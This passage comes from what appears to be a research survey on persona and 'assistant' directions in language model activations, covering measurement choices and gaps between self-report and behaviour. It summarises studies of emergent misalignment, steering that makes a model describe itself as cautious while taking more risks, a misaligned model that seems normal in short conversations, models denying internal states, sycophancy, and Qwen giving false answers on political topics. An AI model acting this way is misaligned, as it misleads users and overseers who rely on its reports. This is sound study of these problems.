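A direction can also appear to cause an effect because it overlaps with another direction that does. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested for this in Qwen2.5-14B by having the model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The Assistant Axis lacks this control because it compares responses with different wording.

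The differences from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would explain. Nadaf used them to define a persona subspace, a small set of directions. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow set of bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

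The subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, so removing it might have worked by changing how assistant-like the model was. To check, Nadaf removed the overlap with the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the experiment with the rest. The rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%.

Preventing misalignment therefore didn't require removing the assistant direction, although the overlap alone might have suggested that this direction was responsible. Similarly, the steering effects of the Assistant Axis might come partly from narrower directions that overlap with it, such as one for recklessness. Nadaf's result doesn't show that the assistant direction has no effect of its own. Testing that would require removing only that direction from the subspace.

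The intervention was also not very selective. Removing the subspace during fine-tuning kept the model from giving even the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36%. A set of directions can therefore be essential while a model acquires a disposition but account for only about a third of how the disposition shows up later, which is when the assistant distance is measured.

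## Does the reading change with the way the direction was found?

To find an assistant direction, researchers have to choose a formula, a list of roles, a layer, a set of tokens, a kind of text and a language. A successful steering experiment can't show which of the resulting directions to measure with. The direction barely changes when researchers use fewer roles and questions, but it can change a lot with the tokens, the kind of text or the language.

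### What a cosine of 0.71 allows

Anyone who uses the assistant distance needs to know whether two directions give readings that agree, but studies usually report the cosine between the directions instead. For example, in each model that Lu and colleagues studied, the Assistant Axis and the first principal component of the role vectors have a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

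If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between readings along two directions would equal the cosine between the directions. If the readings were also normally distributed, the two directions would disagree about which of two random responses is closer to the assistant in arccos(cosine)/π of cases:

| Cosine between directions | Pairs of responses ranked in opposite order |
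|---|---|
| 0.97 | 8% |
| 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.37 | 38% |
| 0 | 50% |

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the agreement can be better or worse than this. With a cosine of 0.71, we can write the Assistant Axis as 0.71*w* + 0.70*z*, where *w* is the first component and *z* is some direction at right angles to it. Suppose that activations vary independently along *w* and *z*, with standard deviations *s*_w and *s*_z. The correlation between the two readings is then

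0.71*s*_w / √(0.71²*s*_w² + 0.70²*s*_z²)

This is 0.95 if activations vary three times as much along *w* as along *z*, and 0.32 if the reverse is true.

For the role vectors themselves, the correlation can't fall below the cosine, because the first component is the direction along which they vary most, and their positions along it are uncorrelated with their positions along any perpendicular direction. It could fall below the cosine for ordinary conversations, where most of the variance lies outside persona space.

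Lu and colleagues also tracked conversations along the first component. They found drift most often in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, as they had with the axis, but some writing conversations started low on this component and then moved back toward the assistant. The choice of formula therefore affected the shape of some curves but not the main conclusion.

The method used to find the direction mattered more in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of the Llama model in the main experiments. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default assistant was not at either end, so position along that component would not have measured distance from the assistant.

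Trait directions show a similar mismatch. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyses 385 of them in Qwen 2.5-7B. Their first component accounts for 36.6% of the variance, but its cosine with their average is only 0.296. An average and a first component from the same data can therefore point in quite different directions.

Yoo and colleagues tried a third formula, the persona vector method. They treated "assistant" as a trait and contrasted it with five roles from the far end of the axis. In English, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published Assistant Axis.

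### Fewer roles, different prompts

Yoo and colleagues computed an English axis from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and it had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent English runs with these smaller lists had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, so using fewer roles and questions changed the axis little more than repeating the procedure did. The axes agreed this closely even though Yoo and colleagues recorded the default assistant only without a system prompt, while the original procedure also used four neutral system prompts.

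But they picked the 30 roles at random from the original list, which preserves its mix of characters, with an alien, a genie and a shaman alongside a doctor and a teacher. The high cosine shows that the original list was longer than it needed to be, but not that a list with a different mix, such as one made up only of professions, would give the same axis.

Other studies have changed the contrast. *Many Are My Names* uses 40 neutral prompts that a user could as plausibly address to the assistant as to a character such as Poppy, a talking dog. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) subtracted activations on prompts that disrupt the default persona from activations on prompts that elicit it, in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies describe the result as an assistant axis or something close to it, but neither axis comes from a model that Lu and colleagues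 studied, so we can't compare either axis with theirs by cosine.

Zhong and Li's axis shows how narrow such a direction can be. Its cosine with a direction for a compliant persona was 0.100 in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen, and its cosine with the direction for refusing requests was −0.118 and −0.060. These cosines are small, though mostly larger than those with a random direction, which stayed below 0.045. Moving an activation 10 units along the compliant direction would change its position on this axis by only about 1 unit, so a model could become much more compliant with little change in its assistant distance.

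The choice of helper models seems to matter less. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge that decides which responses count. For each of four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine of at least 0.93. *PERSONA* (2026) varied the model that wrote the contrasting prompts, and the resulting vectors still steered Llama 3 8B well. It compared scores after steering rather than the directions themselves, so it is weaker evidence that readings would agree.

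### Which layer to read

A raw distance of 10 units means different things at different layers, because activations get longer as they pass through a model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which tracks a trait through a series of models that learn from one another, gives the clearest figures. The average projection onto its trait axis rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27 of 28. Divided by the typical activation length at each layer, the projection was 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at layers 16 and 24. Most of the raw growth therefore came from longer activations, and the relative projection stopped rising around the middle of the model.

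The direction also changes between layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that persona vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B change sharply at certain layers. Activations for ordinary text do not change sharply at those layers, so the changes seem to be specific to persona information. Researchers therefore need to find a new direction at each layer, as Lu and colleagues did, rather than reuse one from a distant layer.

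The best layer depends on what the direction is for. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compares how similar traits are inside Qwen 2.5-7B with how similar people think they are. The two matched best at layer 20 of 28 under all three ways of prompting for a trait. But in *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that layer 11 of the same model worked best for steering behaviours such as taking risks or staying organised.

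The best steering layers also differed between model families. They were about 27% of the way through the Llama models, 41% to 51% through the Qwen models and 44% to 49% through the Gemma models. Taking the middle layer of every model may therefore select a different stage of processing in each.

None of these results shows how much an assistant distance would change between layers. A direct check would be to project the same responses onto the axis at several layers and correlate the readings. If the responses kept the same order, the choice of layer would hardly matter once the distances were rescaled.

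### Which tokens to average

Lu and colleagues averaged activations over every token of a response. Zhong and Li recorded activations at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response, and also averaged them over the whole response, but their experiments used only those from the end of the prompt. A reading taken there isn't affected by the style of the reply, which the model hasn't written yet, but it also misses any persona that emerges partway through the reply.

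When a model reasons before it answers, researchers must also choose whether to derive the direction from the reasoning or the answer. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this choice on 20 behavioural patterns. For each scenario, they prepared a pair of rationales for two sensible options and a pair of final answers choosing those options. They subtracted activations within each pair and averaged the differences to get one axis from the rationales and another from the answers. The average cosine between the two axes was only 0.37.

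In one scenario, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide what to do with six bags of groceries scattered around a kitchen. Steering with either axis made it leave the groceries in their bags, but the explanations it generated differed. With the axis from the rationales, the explanation was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible. With the axis from the answers, it was that the model wasn't in the mood to unpack and that searching through the bags later was no big deal. Liu and colleagues call the second result trait drift, because the model makes the intended choice for an unintended reason. They trace it to the answers, whose activations combine the behaviour with a way of talking about it.

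The Assistant Axis comes entirely from answers, since Lu and colleagues used models that did not reason first, so it may have the same mixture of attitude and style. But Liu and colleagues used rationales prepared for their study, not the models' own private reasoning. The gap between an axis from a model's real reasoning and one from its answers could be smaller or larger than the gap they found.

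### Descriptions, dialogue and stories

A change in the kind of text can have nearly as large an effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for an "evil" direction in the base model OLMo 3 7B in three ways:

- Description: the prompt describes a character called Alex and starts a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet.
- Dialogue: the prompt is an everyday conversation that stops just before Alex speaks.
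- Narration: the prompt gives a neutral scenario and some example stories, and the model continues with a story of its own.

Directions found from different kinds of text all had pairwise cosines below 0.5, in both OLMo and a second model, Apertus 8B. The choice of judge doesn't explain these low cosines. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, each direction had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.99 with its earlier version, and directions from different kinds of text still had cosines below 0.5.

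All three directions still made OLMo more evil. Averaged over tests with all three kinds of text, a judge's rating was 1.6 out of 100 without steering. Steering raised it by 12.8 points with the direction from descriptions, 9.9 with the one from dialogue and 12.2 with the one from narration. The kind of evil differed, though. The direction from descriptions produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the one from dialogue produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little cruelty for its own sake. The pattern was different in Apertus, where the direction from dialogue produced more cruelty, so these associations may not hold across models.

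The same could be true of "not the assistant". Lu and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues both derived their axes from answers to questions in a chat. When a model co-writes a novel, its activations reflect narration as well as whatever persona it has, and an axis found from answers may not separate the two. Researchers could check by having the default assistant and the role-play characters write dialogue and stories too, then testing whether the new axes rank a common set of responses in the same order.

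### The same assistant in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues' study of Qwen 3 32B is the most thorough test of how a single choice, in this case language, affects the Assistant Axis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate every prompt and question from English into 30 languages, found a separate axis in each language, and compared the results with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%.

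The cosine between a language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. The high-resource group averaged 0.846, the medium-resource group 0.777 and the low-resource group only 0.577. The cosine's rank correlation with a language's share of web text was 0.774. Axes were also longer in languages with more web text (ρ = 0.904), meaning the default assistant was further from the average role-play character in those languages.

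Noise explains little of the low cosine, 0.378, between the Swahili and English axes. The axes from two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, compared with 0.969 for English. If the true Swahili and English axes were identical and the errors were independent, we would expect a cosine of about √(0.886 × 0.969), or 0.93. Dividing the observed 0.378 by 0.93 gives an estimate of 0.41 for the true cosine.

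The axes still seem to share a contrast between practical and literary language, as well as any contrast between characters. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The top word for the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. At the other end, the Chinese word for "eternal" was among the top ten in 27 languages.

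#### Where the default assistant falls

Yoo and colleagues then projected the default assistant in each language onto the English axis, averaging over layers 46 to 53, and measured each position relative to the English threshold for activation capping. Only English was above the threshold, so a cap calibrated in English would alter the assistant's ordinary behaviour in every other language. The change would be largest in the languages with the least web text, because the default's position rose with a language's web share (ρ = 0.831). The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B (ρ = 0.862) and Llama 3.3 70B (ρ = 0.657).

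A model's default in Swahili is further from the assistant end than its default in Spanish, which seems to support the proposal that assistant distance measures underspecification. The model has presumably seen fewer examples of the assistant in Swahili, so training may have settled less of its behaviour in that language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain their results, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to the data.

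Alternatively, the English axis may partly detect which language a response is in. Swahili activations differ from English ones for many reasons unrelated to character, such as grammar and how the model splits words into tokens. If any of those differences lies along the English axis, every Swahili response will shift along it, whatever character the model is playing.

Comparing two Swahili positions removes a shift of this kind. Let *d* be the Swahili default mean, *r* the Swahili role mean, and *u* the English axis scaled to length one. If language adds the same vector *s* to both means, then

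(*d* + *s*) · *u* − (*r* + *s*) · *u* = (*d* − *r*) · *u*

The right-hand side equals the length of the Swahili axis multiplied by its cosine with the English axis, which is 0.378. Yoo and colleagues' longest axis at layer 32 is the Chinese one, at 28.25 units, so the Swahili gap is at most 28.25 × 0.378, or 10.7 units. The English gap is 23.17 units, so the English axis separates the Swahili assistant from Swahili role-play less than half as widely as it separates the English versions.

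A uniform language shift can't produce this result, so at least some of the difference between languages involves the contrast between characters. But this doesn't show that the Swahili assistant is underspecified, because the gap would also narrow if Qwen wrote less vivid pirates and ghosts in Swahili, or if the translated prompts, which no native speakers checked, described them badly.

#### What the controls rule out

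Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Keep only the first 96 tokens of each response | Default position still rises with web share (ρ = 0.813) |
| Vocabulary unlike English | Add lexical distance from English to a regression with web share | Only web share significantly predicts similarity to the English axis |
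| Words split into more tokens | Add tokens per character to the regression | Both predict similarity to the English axis; only web share predicts axis length |
| Longer activations overall | Divide each axis by the language's typical activation length | Correlation of axis length with web share falls from 0.904 to 0.820 |
| Differences in role-play alone | Compare only the default means | Similarity to the English default still rises with web share (ρ = 0.865) |

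The token result partly supports the language explanation, because how finely a model splits a word doesn't depend on who is speaking. The comparison of default means doesn't separate the two explanations, since the means could differ because of language, persona or both. A better control would be to project translations of a passage with no particular speaker, such as an encyclopedia entry, onto the English axis. If their positions also rose with web share, much of the trend would be due to language.

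The findings also held when Yoo and colleagues used the persona vector method, but the differences were smaller. For low-resource languages, the average cosine with English was 0.713 with this method and 0.577 with the Assistant Axis. The two methods also agreed less in those languages, where the average cosine between their directions for the same language was 0.596, compared with 0.771 in high-resource languages. The choice of method therefore affects the direction most in the languages where the proposal would predict the least settled persona.

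Yoo and colleagues also tested how far the model had to move to become harmful. They prompted it to play an amoral chatbot and measured how far its clearly harmful answers were from its default in the same language. As a fraction of the typical activation length, the average distance was 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource languages. They see this as consistent with a low-resource default that starts closer to role-play.

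The test covered only eight languages, though, and the confidence intervals for the high- and low-resource groups overlap. The gap between the default and role-play is also narrower in low-resource languages, so a shorter move might cover the same share of it.

#### Chinese as an exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its axis has a cosine of 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its cosine with the other non-English axes averages 0.509, while those axes average 0.785 with one another. Yet the Chinese default is closer to the assistant end of the English axis than the default in any other non-English language.

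The direction shows that the Chinese and English assistants differ from role-play in different ways, although that position alone would make the Chinese assistant seem the most like the English one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be partly defined by following rules, because Qwen 3 models refuse or give false answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. The Jacobian lens also linked "adherence" to the assistant end of the Chinese axis. If they are right, training has specified an extra part of the Chinese persona that distance along the English axis would largely miss.

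#### How much the language of the axis matters for steering

Yoo and colleagues got similar results whether they steered with a language's own axis or the English one, even though the axes point in such different directions. When they steered away from the assistant, the rates of harmful help differed by only 2.1 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00002). When they steered toward the assistant, the language's own axis reduced harmful help slightly more at every strength, but the difference was significant only at the weakest strength, where it was 1.8 points.

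One explanation is that the part of the direction shared by all the languages accounts for most of the effect on harmful answers. The parts that differ would then change the readings but have little effect on the answers, which would fit the idea that those parts represent language more than character. But the study tested only one kind of behaviour, and an average over nine languages could hide larger effects in some of them.

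Results for sentiment seem to depend more on the language of the direction. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares a direction built from English word lists with one built from word lists in several languages. In Gemma 3, the multilingual direction consistently worked better in lower-resource languages. A multilingual assistant direction might reduce the influence of any one language on the readings, but it would also make real differences, such as the Chinese one, harder to see.

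None of this evidence measures how much the assistant's answers vary in each language. Testing the proposal would require comparing the distances with disagreement scores in languages such as Spanish and Swahili.

### Comparing models and stages of training

Raw distances from two models have no common unit, so we have to rescale them before comparing them. In the invented example below, a response in each model is 10 units from that model's default.

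| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance from the default | 10 | 10 |
| Typical activation length | 100 | 200 |
| Gap between the default and role means | 40 | 20 |
| Distance as a fraction of activation length | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Distance as a fraction of the gap | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Dividing by activation length makes the response in model A look twice as far from the assistant, while dividing by the gap makes it look half as far. The right choice depends on the purpose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale their steering by activation length so that a push has the same relative strength at every stage of training. For measuring distance from the assistant, dividing by the gap is usually more useful, because 0 always means the default and 1 the average role-play character.

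This fraction also has drawbacks. A model that only partly adopts its roles has a narrow gap, so a small movement looks large. Every model's default assistant has a distance of 0 by construction, so the fraction can't show that one default assistant is less specified than another. Researchers could instead divide a response's distance by the standard deviation of the default assistant's responses to find out whether that response is unusual for its model.

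Rescaling can't correct for a direction that turns during training. The earliest point at which Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors from OLMo was 0.22% of the way through pre-training. These vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pre-training, and most of the turning happened early. Measuring every checkpoint along the final direction will therefore give poor readings for the early ones. If researchers instead find a new direction at each checkpoint, they will be comparing positions along different directions. Reporting both measurements would show whether a change in the reading depends on which method is used.

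The problem is probably smaller between a finished base model and its chat version. Lu and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma 2 27B and found that each role's vectors in the two models had a cosine above 0.99. Some of that agreement may come from features that all the role vectors share, since activations in one layer often have a large common component. The first principal components, which leave out the average role vector, had a cosine of 0.93.

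Directions are harder to compare across model families, because the models' activations have different numbers of coordinates and the coordinates in one model don't correspond to those in another. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, address this by giving every model the same 300 anchor prompts. They subtract each model's average activation over these prompts from its activation on each one, then take the cosine between a behavioural direction and each difference. Each direction becomes a list of 300 cosines, which researchers can compare between models of any size.

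The average cosine between these lists was 0.79 among models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, across ten contrasts that included refusal, sycophancy and sentiment. The average between those models and Gemma 2 was only 0.19. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that gave the best alignment between families, so 0.79 may be somewhat too high. Some of their contrasts also compare different subjects, such as toxic comments with news articles, and the lists may be more similar across models for subjects than for personas.

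None of the ten contrasts separates the default assistant from role-play, but the same method could compare Assistant Axes from different model families. Kim and Han scale each direction to length one before taking the cosines, so the method would compare only the directions and couldn't show whether 10 units in Llama are equivalent to 10 units in Qwen.

Gemma 2 27B, one of the three models in the original research, orders roles along its first component much as Qwen and Llama do. This suggests that Gemma's poor alignment does not extend to the Assistant Axis, where it would be a concern. Ranking the same characters in each model may therefore be a better way to compare assistant directions than using their cosines with unrelated prompts.

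## What if activations and self-reports disagree?

Asking a model who it is or how it would act is an easier way to study its persona than reading its activations, and outsiders can do it without access to them. But the two methods will sometimes conflict. A model may describe itself as an ordinary assistant while its activations are far from the default along the assistant direction, or it may make strange claims about itself while its activations look normal. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour to find out what such a disagreement means. A model can make any claim about itself, and activations aren't a sure guide either, because experiments with other directions show that changing them can alter either a model's self-reports or its choices without altering the other.

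### Agreement that comes from the method

The Assistant Axis partly reflects what models say about themselves, because the role-play that Lu and colleagues used for it almost never mentions being an AI. Suppose that a mention adds a vector *g* to a response's average activation, and that a share *p* of default responses contain one. The axis is then

*v* = *v*₀ + *pg*

where *v*₀ is what the axis would be without any mentions. If *g* is at right angles to *v*₀, mentioning being an AI raises a response's projection by *p*|*g*|² / |*v*|, even if its character is otherwise the same.

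Lu and colleagues also relied on self-reports in their steering tests, where they used a model's answers to questions such as "Who are you?" to judge whether it had adopted a role. So if a model has a reading near the assistant end and says it is an AI, the agreement is weak evidence about its persona. Researchers could reduce the overlap between the two measures by building the axis only from responses that don't mention being an AI. They could also compare readings with self-reports on other subjects, such as the model's willingness to take risks.

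Sometimes the agreement goes beyond this overlap. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, Qwen 3 32B changed how it treated the user as well as how it described itself. It first said that it was not aware in the way the user was. As the user kept pressing, the reading along the assistant direction fell, and Qwen ended up calling the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind, even though the user had mentioned that their family was worried.

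### Steering what a model says and what it does

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) tested whether the same change in activations affects both a model's self-report and its behaviour. It did not use the Assistant Axis or any other assistant direction, so its results apply to assistant distance only by analogy.

Researchers steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along directions meant to represent risk-taking. They measured behaviour with two games. In one, the model chooses how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties, and in the other it chooses how far to inflate a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one specifically about risky activities. They ran the games and questionnaires in separate conversations so that a model could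 not match its choices to answers it had just given.

Kocielnik and colleagues used nine methods, in four families, to find a direction. Most of the methods subtracted average activations on cautious material from those on risk-seeking material. They then steered the model both ways along each direction and recorded the difference in the probabilities of its answers. For comparison, they did the same with eight random directions per model. The effects below are in standard deviations of the random directions' effects, and they counted only effects above 3.5.

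| Source of the direction | Methods | Median effect on choices | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of description changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Stronger steering with these directions did not change choices either. Directions from the model's own choices changed choices in all 16 combinations, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports.

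Each direction mostly affected the kind of output it came from. This was true even between the two games, where a direction derived from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. So the study did not find a general direction for risky behaviour, and the model's behaviours may be as separate from each other as its choices are from its self-reports.

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed choices in 11 of 16 combinations and self-reports in 24 of 32. But one instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, which also tells the model to produce a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for surface cues such as quantities, wording and answer format. The instructions then kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), while directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. This correction may remove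 too much, because players in these games take more risk by choosing larger numbers.

#### Setting report and action against each other

The directions that affected choices were nearly at right angles to those that affected self-reports, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them. With *B* for a behaviour direction and *S* for a self-report direction, both of length one, they steered along

(1 − β)*B* + *s*β*S*

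after rescaling it to length one. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and *s* was either +1 or −1. If *B* and *S* are exactly at right angles and β is 0.5, the result is 0.71*B* + 0.71*S* or 0.71*B* − 0.71*S*. Switching the sign reverses the push on self-report and leaves the push on behaviour unchanged.

With *s* = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction 91% of the time. With *s* = −1, they moved in opposite directions 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

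These experiments test steering, and a direction that steers a behaviour may still be a poor measure of it. They also cover only risk-taking, single decisions and fairly small models. But one of the methods that changed self-reports and not choices is similar to the one used to build the Assistant Axis. It averages a model's activations over responses given while playing a bold, risk-seeking character. The Assistant Axis might therefore also track how a model presents itself better than what it chooses. However, steering along the Assistant Axis does change how often models give harmful answers, so it affects more than self-description.

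### Personas that change the questionnaire

Assigned personas can produce the same split without any steering. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and tests of behaviour. To measure sycophancy, for example, they asked a model about a moral dilemma, asked again after a user had expressed the opposite view, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

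Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested which measurements predicted whether a model had received it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the estimated odds that a model had received the persona by about 50 (β = 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (β = 0.03). Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed the models' questionnaire answers but did not reliably change their risk-taking. The sycophancy result depended somewhat on the persona's wording, and at least one wording had a small but significant effect.

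Self-reports also became steadier after post-training. Han and colleagues repeated personality questions with six pairs of base and chat models, and the chat models' scores on the five main traits varied about 40% less. Judging by questionnaires alone, we would conclude that post-training had specified much of the persona. But they gave the behavioural tests only to chat models, so we don't know whether post-training made choices steadier too.

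One objection is that broad traits also predict specific actions poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions in a particular task, such as how carefully they planned to turn over cards. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, intentions and attitudes correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across three tasks, about as high as in people, but broad traits still predicted almost nothing.

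Much of this agreement depended on the model being able to see its earlier answers. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty (how well a model's stated confidence holds up) fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the 11 models kept a significantly positive correlation overall. Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases, but did not restore their correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

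The link broke because the models' behaviour changed more than their self-reports did, which is relevant to underspecification. Their self-reports on sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (*r* = 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour with the questionnaire was uncorrelated with their behaviour without it (*r* = −0.02). In Qwen 235B this second correlation was −0.96, so removing the questionnaire almost exactly reversed the pattern across conditions. No self-report can predict behaviour that depends this heavily on whether a questionnaire came first. A gap between report and behaviour may therefore mean that the behaviour is unsettled, even if the report is steady.

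Self-reports can disagree with behaviour even when the questions are written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements about matters such as needless refusals and unrequested detail, and each model responded to every statement 30 times. It reports that the models described themselves consistently, but verbosity was the only factor on which their self-reports matched their behaviour.

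### Playing a character without sharing its beliefs

A persona can also change what a model asserts without much changing what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. The researchers wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and other false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

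They trained a linear classifier, called a truth probe, on the model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, and used it to measure whether the model represented a statement as true. They also tested how firmly a model held a belief by writing the false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, replying that many experts disagreed, and checking whether the model still affirmed it. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

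When prompted to be a historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity every time, so the prompt worked by the usual standard. But the truth probe's scores barely changed. Claims the character would have believed scored slightly higher than matched claims it would have rejected, but still scored in the range of false statements.

Training produced a wider range of results in the same model. The shift below is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full distance between typical false and typical true statements.

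| Training | Shift of false claims toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The finding that role-play does not change a model's beliefs therefore does not hold under emergent misalignment. It holds only partly under Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of a character and on the character's descriptions of itself. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the misaligned model was tested on different falsehoods, and the largest shift was for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, so a short conversation with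 it would probably have seemed normal even though its representation of truth had shifted.

A truth probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is, so these results don't prove that a model holds beliefs in any deeper sense. Sturgeon and colleagues did find that claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was only 0.21.

They did not measure assistant distance. A model prompted to play Aristotle is presumably far from the assistant end. If so, a distant reading would be compatible with an almost unchanged view of the facts. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis for Llama 3.3 70B, among other models, so researchers could take both readings on the same responses.

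### Self-reports that depend on internal states

Some self-reports depend on what is happening inside a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported noticing something and connected it with shouting. It could not have inferred this from its own reply, because it had not yet written anything related to the concept.

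Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, but even occasional success shows that a report can depend causally on an internal state.

Lindsey also points out that a self-report can be accurate without this kind of dependence. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it to say so. Similarly, a model could keep giving its trained answer to questions such as "Who are you?" after its persona had changed.

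Later experiments found a similar ability in open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 3 27B sometimes detected an injected concept and never reported one when there was none. The base model reported one about 40% of the time whether or not it was there, so the ability to tell the difference came from post-training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text the same and identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it reports the change to be. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) shows that models can also learn to report how heavily they weigh different features when choosing between options, such as two flats.

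Post-training can hide this ability as well as create it. When researchers removed Gemma's direction for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a related case in which a model denies an injection in its written answer, but its next-token probabilities reveal it. A model that reports nothing unusual may therefore be denying out of habit, so researchers should record the probability of each answer as well as the answer.

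The ability also depends on the persona. When the prompt replaced the user and assistant with characters called Alice and Bob, or asked for a story, Gemma began to report injections that had not happened. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B's ability to recognise its own writing is specific to the default assistant's writing and does not carry over to other personas. Self-reports may therefore become less trustworthy as a model moves away from the assistant, where an independent check on the activation reading would be most useful.

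Some of these successes have simpler explanations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) argues that a model might locate a change in its activations without any general ability to inspect itself, because the change leaves an easily readable trace. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), simple classifiers given only the input layer matched or beat models at predicting labels derived from the models' activations, so success at that task doesn't require access to the later layers.

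#### How a question can change the answer

Asking for a self-report can also disturb the state that researchers want to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight models through 100 conversations each. After every reply, they made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to rate itself from 0 to 9 on one of four states, such as happiness or focus. They compared the rating with the projection of the model's activations onto a direction for the same state, measured before the question and at the start of the answer.

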